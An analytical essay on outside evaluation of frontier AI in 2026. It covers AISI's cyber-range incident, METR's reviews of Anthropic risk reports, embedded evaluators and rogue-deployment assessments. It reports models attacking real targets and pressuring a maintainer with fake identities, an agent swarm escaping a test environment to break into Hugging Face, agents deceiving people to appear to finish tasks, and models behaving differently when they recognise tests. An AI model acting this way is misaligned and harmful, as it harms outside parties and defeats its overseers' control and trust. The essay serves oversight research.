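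Between July 25 and 28, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

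In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from a general system, and the tests themselves had no live monitoring.

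Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would do this again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. One early transgression may therefore have made others more likely. Isolating the runs from one another within AISI's own systems would not have prevented this, because the messages were on a public site. AISI would have had to restrict internet access.

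Some of the tasks were also broken. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some runs put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. An impossible task can push a model towards breaking rules, which is useful if the evaluators intended it but otherwise makes the results confusing. The mistake doesn't fully explain the incident, as the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

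### Why did newer models behave better?

After the incidents, Anthropic and AISI each built simulated replicas of them to see how other models would act. In a replica of Anthropic's most serious case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer models also behaved better in AISI's replicas of its incident. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

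Anthropic has some evidence for its view. It found that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, had generally declined from one released model to the next. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on a separate test. The second finding is stronger evidence, because released models differ from each other in many ways at once. But training could also improve the test score by teaching a model to recognise tests and behave well in them. Research by Apollo Research in July gives some support to AISI's worry. It found that the reinforcement learning developers use on their products makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe their grader rewards.

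Awareness of being tested could have skewed the results in either direction. A model may attack more freely if it thinks its targets are simulated, because it expects nobody to get hurt, but it may hold back if it thinks its own conduct is being tested. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure could therefore be too high or too low as a forecast of behaviour on real systems, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from it.

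AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The report found similar results in other companies' models. It therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

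This advice makes a bad result harder to excuse, but it can't make a good one more convincing. The drop from 80% to 30% is good evidence that something changed between the models, but much weaker evidence that the newer ones would be safer on a real network. More replicas of the same kind would add little. Records of how the models behave in ordinary work would help more, because the models have less reason to suspect a test there.

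### Containment against realism

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls it essential that test environments prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in cyber tests, and it is adding monitors that can block an action during a test. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

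These measures would probably have prevented both sets of incidents, but they make behaviour tests harder, because a network with no outside connection gives a model one more reason to suspect it is being tested. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic enough by controlling exactly which connections a model can make. An evaluator could also show a model a convincing copy of an outside service, much as OpenAI's simulator imitates tools, though a good copy takes work to build and the model may still notice its flaws.

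AISI also lost some access because of the incident. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, and in September eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release. Mythos 5.1 was one of the two models that Anthropic had just reported were better behaved, so an outside check before release would have been especially useful.

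## Outside reviews of companies' risk reports

A test covers one ability or kind of behaviour, so a developer has to combine many test results with facts about a model's training, monitoring and security to judge how dangerous the model is. Anthropic explains this reasoning in risk reports, where it argues that the risk is low. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

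### How a review works

Anthropic's pilot report starts from nine "risk pathways", or ways a model could help bring about a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic explains why each one is unlikely. The explanations rely on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it is unreliable on long, complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably has no stable dangerous goals.

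METR grades the problems it finds in the evidence and reasoning behind each claim as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real doubt about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably does. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews.

For both of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR also compared the full text with the redacted public version. It asked whether Anthropic had described the redactions honestly and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements.

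### The pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run for a document that Anthropic's safety policy will require once its models pass a certain capability threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

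For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's critique, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of the assumptions behind its review. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. A model trained that way may learn to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning but still act on them.

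Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the draft, because Anthropic believed what it had written. METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

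METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was low. Its main objection was that the model could act on misaligned aims by something like instinct, without spelling them out in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR considered such behavior unlikely in a model of such limited ability.

An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, while the published version listed 12, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of them in the meantime. Bowman and colleagues write that the review also led to training changes meant to make the model's reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. However, pressure on the reasoning remained a problem. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), has a section on how much Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to grading.

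### One survey, two reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared the full text of its risk report and an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model recognised its artificial test scenarios, or how this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

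In one of its answers, Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them.

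Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Better writing could fix most of these problems, such as the report's failure to state which abilities a model would need for sabotage. In its review of the revised text, METR (2026) kept its objections about evaluation awareness and the survey, which Anthropic could answer only with new research.

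METR discussed the survey again in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this time after seeing the questions. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. The key question also appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

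METR also learned that one of the five employees had never given a negative answer. Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no, and METR had repeated the mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers. METR had rightly suspected this part of the survey, but it needed the underlying records to find out what was wrong.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. It also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If models did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously.

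METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and to state that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements in tools. Those edits would make the report more accurate, but the survey would still be weak evidence.

### October 2026: low risk, for a reason that may not last

Anthropic published its next report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It makes eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that the company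 would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report, and METR calls the review relatively lightweight. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

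This is a much weaker endorsement than the shared word "low" suggests. A model might never cause a catastrophe because it isn't able to, because it has no inclination to, or because somebody would stop it. If, for illustration, each of these reasons independently cut the risk to 1/20 of what it would otherwise be, all three together would cut it to 1/8,000, but limited ability alone would cut it only to 1/20.

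Limited ability is also the reason most likely to stop holding, because developers are working to make models more capable. More capable models may be better at recognising tests and evading monitors, which could weaken the other two reasons at the same time.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain why METR was dissatisfied. Anthropic bases its claim that unnoticed severe misalignment is "very unlikely" on four supporting claims, each of which is meant to show only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One appeals to experience with earlier models, and another to the company's alignment tests. Together, the four could make a strong case if they would fail independently. But if models have been recognising tests for some time, the record of earlier models and the test results for current ones would be misleading in the same way. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility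 that its models have more evaluation awareness than it believes.

The redactions mattered more in this review than in the earlier ones. METR had thought the public lost little from the redactions in both sabotage reports. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

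### November 2026: an early warning in doubt

The August report also covered the automation of AI research, for which Anthropic had updated its threshold since the previous report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relays the company's statements that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems and that AI made its research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed. The report's attention to speed partly addresses METR's objection in May that full automation was the wrong thing to rule out.

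METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, because it was also working inside the company at the time to assess how much research had sped up.

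These two judgements are compatible, because a developer sets an early-warning threshold below the point of serious danger to leave time to prepare. "Plausible" is also a cautious word, and it is hard to measure how much AI speeds up a company's work. METR had argued in May that employees are poorly calibrated about how much AI affects their work. But a threshold gives little warning if a company may have crossed it without recognising it.

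The review appeared sixteen weeks after the July 15 cut-off. If the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, as The Information reported from METR's newest results, it doubled once in that time. A review on this schedule can help Anthropic decide how to measure its next models, but it comes too late to affect precautions for the models it covers.

### Who controlled publication

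All five reviews drew on confidential material, and the terms for publishing them changed.

| Review | Anthropic's rights | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | To check the text before publication, on the informal understanding that this was to protect confidential material | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | To redact sensitive material and to veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
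| Automated research, May 2026 | To redact sensitive material and to veto publication | None |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | To redact any part and to veto publication | No redactions; minor changes after feedback, none to the conclusions |
| Automated research, November 2026 | To redact non-public information | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they write. In March and May, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders would at least have noticed if a review had not appeared. METR wanted Anthropic to be able to redact future reviews but not veto them, and METR's summary of the November terms mentions no veto.

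Better terms did not let readers see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, reports what METR found inside the company. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The October reviewers worked under a veto but had nothing redacted. They had also seen much less, and a company will want to keep more of a reviewer's findings from competitors when the reviewer looks deeper.

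### Reviews of other developers

All five reviews involve the same developer and the same reviewer. When Bowman and colleagues published the pilot in 2025, they knew of no other frontier developer that had prepared a complete argument of this kind.

The closest counterparts at OpenAI are narrower. METR used a similar checklist of assumptions when it evaluated GPT-5, and it reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating the worst-case risks of gpt-oss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, but for that report METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies instead of reviewing a case that each company had made. It is therefore hard to know how document review would work with a less cooperative company, or with a reviewer that had no test results of its own.

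### Gaps in reasoning and missing facts

Document review is good at finding claims that are stronger than their evidence. In the pilot, METR noticed that Anthropic had ruled out hidden reasoning only on "complex" tasks, without defining complexity, and had then drawn conclusions about simpler kinds of deception. METR also rejected the idea that a model's weakness against jailbreaks shows it can't carry out complicated plans. Reviewers need little confidential information to spot such problems, and companies can fix many of them quickly.

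Facts missing from the report are much harder for reviewers to find. The model in the January cyber-test incident was an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic didn't know about the incident when it wrote its sabotage report on the model, and METR didn't know about it in March, when it was partly reassured by weeks of public use without major incidents. Staff discovered the incident only when they gathered raw records for METR, after two reviews of written arguments about Opus 4.6 had missed it.

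A reviewer can also miss a problem by reviewing only part of a report. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic published its February report during that period, but METR lacked the expertise to review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even a specialist would have been unlikely to find the gap in those sections unless Anthropic had mentioned it.

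Checklists and interviews help because they make a company state its position on matters it might otherwise have left out. But someone has to think of the question, and the person answering has to know the truth. Attacking a system directly avoids both problems. METR also had a staff member spend three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring, who found several new vulnerabilities.

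In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that checking companies' arguments should be the priority. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outsiders to investigate the important questions themselves and publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. This would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

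METR's reviews support much of this, since METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. Still, reviewing an argument can make it more precise. After METR sent its draft review of the Opus 4.6 report in February, Anthropic clarified which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, which gives later investigators something definite to test. Cotra's approach also needs companies to disclose the evidence, and in November Anthropic withheld most of what METR had found most useful.

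## Evaluators working inside the companies

Supporters of embedded evaluation want outsiders to work inside a developer, with access close to that of its own risk staff, so that they can find problems like the January cyber-test incident themselves. METR tried a limited version with four companies in early 2026, and by autumn the heads of several of the largest developers had endorsed the full version.

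### A pilot with four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, to find out whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed companies instead of individual models so that it could repeat the exercise on a schedule, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

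Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, released in May, which did not need the companies' approval.

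METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it combined information from the companies with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to work out how to imitate sunlight. To judge motive, it collected incidents from published model reports, private disclosures by the companies, and cheating in its own evaluations, and put little weight on artificial behaviour tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its permitted scope and how much the agent had done to conceal this.

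On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. Relying on incidents is sensible because models can recognise tests, but METR depended on the companies for internal incidents and could consider only those they had noticed and chose to share.

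METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR did not claim that any agent had tried.

The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on what the agents could not yet do. METR wrote that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

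### What METR conceded to get in

METR told its supporters that the access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But it also published a list of weaknesses in the process.

Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the non-public information that METR wanted to use. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies withdrew besides the four that finished. Because a company that expected to look bad could easily withdraw, a report published on these terms will tend to cover companies that were fairly comfortable with the result.

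The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced decisions like these.

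Dropping a poorly supported claim is ordinary editorial caution, but the missing comparisons between companies are probably a greater loss to readers. METR found that the monitoring systems it examined varied in quality, and a regulator would want to know which company's was worst.

METR stands by its conclusions but wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see. The pilot was still an improvement on contracts that let a company block a report, because no participant could stop publication by objecting to the text.

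### September: an essay, a letter and a contract

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Ball (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei attributed his change of mind partly to AI systems helping to build their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

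His other reason was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task.

Embedded evaluators were meant to make a slowdown verifiable. Amodei proposed giving them access comparable to that of a company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. He said Anthropic's model and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Nolan (2026) described the offer in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* as a standing arrangement, which would be a large change from short tests before each release.

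Anthropic kept the right to redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Krywko reported that Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Within six days Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all posted in support of embedding. The AI Evaluator Forum cited their posts in its open letter of September 18, which set out five conditions for taking the results seriously:

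1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and their pay never depends on what they find.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process that protects only specified interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
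4. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation groups. Some of those groups would be natural candidates for the work, and the condition about other business would exclude many of their larger commercial rivals. They therefore have an interest in the rule, though that doesn't make it a bad one. The signatories saw embedding evaluators as a complement to wider public transparency and to access for independent researchers.

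That same day, Anthropic named an evaluator that does not meet the condition. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

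Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, which together averages at least $400 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the most demanding kind of audit they describe would cost several million dollars. Most of the companies' investment is presumably for hiring and tools that could serve many engagements.

Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly. It says pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. It also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In its letter, the Forum pointed to the AEF-1 standard as a starting point, which METR and other evaluators had already begun to adopt.

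### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators need employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees could do so. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

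The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

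OpenAI disputed this, calling the matter a "breach of trust" and saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 9, 2026).

Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still pass on something company procedure forbids, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against people who are causing it trouble. OpenAI had not disclosed what information the three shared, so outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

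The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in. An employee who has read about the case may well give an evaluator shorter answers.

The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation and call for candid conversations with staff, but they don't protect the staff. Developers could reduce employees' uncertainty by telling them in writing what they may share with each evaluator and whom to ask when in doubt.

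### Anthropic's terms

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. The company aims for evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

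Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard because it declines payment. Accenture is large enough that it may not need Anthropic's money, but it has built so much of its own work on Claude Code that it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

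Even METR is not fully independent in this sense. After the spring pilot, it wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to do its most valuable work depends on that developer, even if someone else pays its staff.

Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, so it would bring direct experience of what badly contained agents can do.

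### METR's assessment of the pace of research

The first large result of METR's work inside Anthropic came out on November 5. METR had set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

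*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. This may be partly because Anthropic announced its new access terms only after about nine of the eleven weeks had passed. METR did have internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

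METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this condition from its opening, where it reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

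The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

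METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and the pace without it would have been 1.2, so AI assistance would make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

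Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate, but recent internal models make that hard to maintain. Including the internal models raised the headline estimate only from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic report, to 1.9, which is well within the margin of error.

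The compute data were probably more valuable. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. An outsider could not have ruled that out with much confidence, because developers keep most training compute figures secret.

Readers can check much less of this than METR could. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. One of the most worrying conclusions was that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That conclusion has little public support because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

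Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR drew a firmer conclusion from the assessment than METR did in its companion review of the risk report. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

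This uncertainty would make it hard for evaluators to verify a slowdown, as Amodei plans for them to do. Suppose Anthropic promised to cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 times the old rate to 1.5. Both figures are well within METR's range, so evaluators could not tell from the same measurement whether the company had kept its promise. They could more easily verify a promise about something they can observe directly, such as the start date or size of a training run.

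### What other developers have done since

Of the other developers, OpenAI has taken the clearest steps. It published principles for third-party assessments in September, then made the November agreements, whose terms Mowshowitz found weaker than promised.

Anthropic has also signed a White House accord on superintelligence in which companies pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This pledge is looser than the September promises, since a developer could argue that it was complying by continuing to send its models to outside testers shortly before release.

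Google and Meta had already given METR access to internal models and company information in the spring pilot. Embedding evaluators, which Hassabis supports, would commit Google to considerably more, including giving them a place among its staff. Apollo Research warned at the end of September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked sufficient access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

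### Capture and redaction

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk soon start going to staff drinks on Fridays. He said they become part of the company and find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

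Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing. This makes his objection difficult to act on, because auditors would also make friends through the conversations he wants them to have. Evaluators could limit this risk by rotating staff, or by having colleagues who never enter the building review the conclusions.

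Keeping evaluators outside the companies would not make them independent either. METR says its relationships with companies influenced the spring report, even though the arrangement was mostly an exchange of information and model access. Embedding evaluators probably makes this pressure stronger and more personal, but it also gives them a chance to find things that a company would never have thought to tell them.

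METR's November work is weak evidence against capture. The conclusion that Anthropic may have missed its own early warning was awkward for the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was apparently not confirming what it already believed. But the main finding matched what Amodei had been arguing since September. A harder test will come when an embedded team finds something that Anthropic's leaders would prefer not to be true.

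The November assessment gives more support to the objection about redaction. Chiodo said in September that a company that reserves the right in its first proposal to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected commercial and political interests to decide what a company redacts. Seven weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

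That reason is commercial, but it is also about safety if one accepts Amodei's case for slowing the field down. It would probably satisfy the Forum too, since the Forum's third condition allows redactions to protect intellectual property. Stricter enforcement of the Forum's rules might thus have changed little in November.

Chiodo's verdict still seems too strong. METR published its main conclusions freely and could tell readers when missing evidence mattered to those conclusions, which the older approval contracts did not guarantee. Readers must trust METR's account of what it saw, but they no longer have to guess whether anything is missing. A second evaluator with the same access could check that account without making any secrets public, and having several evaluators at each company, as the Forum calls for, would make such checks possible.

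Some people could also see the unredacted version. The Forum wants evaluators to be able to speak to company boards and other oversight bodies without anyone filtering what they say. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand METR's full report and, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested, to subpoena Anthropic for it. Legislators could then read the bottleneck analysis without other developers learning from it, unless someone leaked it.

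## What companies and governments do with the findings

An outside evaluation makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. Most of what the public knows about whether anyone does comes from the companies, one case at a time. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues attempted a systematic count in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026.

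### 179 significant findings, 25 documented responses

The study covers 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper and colleagues identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports and classified 211 as adverse. To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. The last condition makes the results harder for the industry to dismiss, because developers set that standard themselves.

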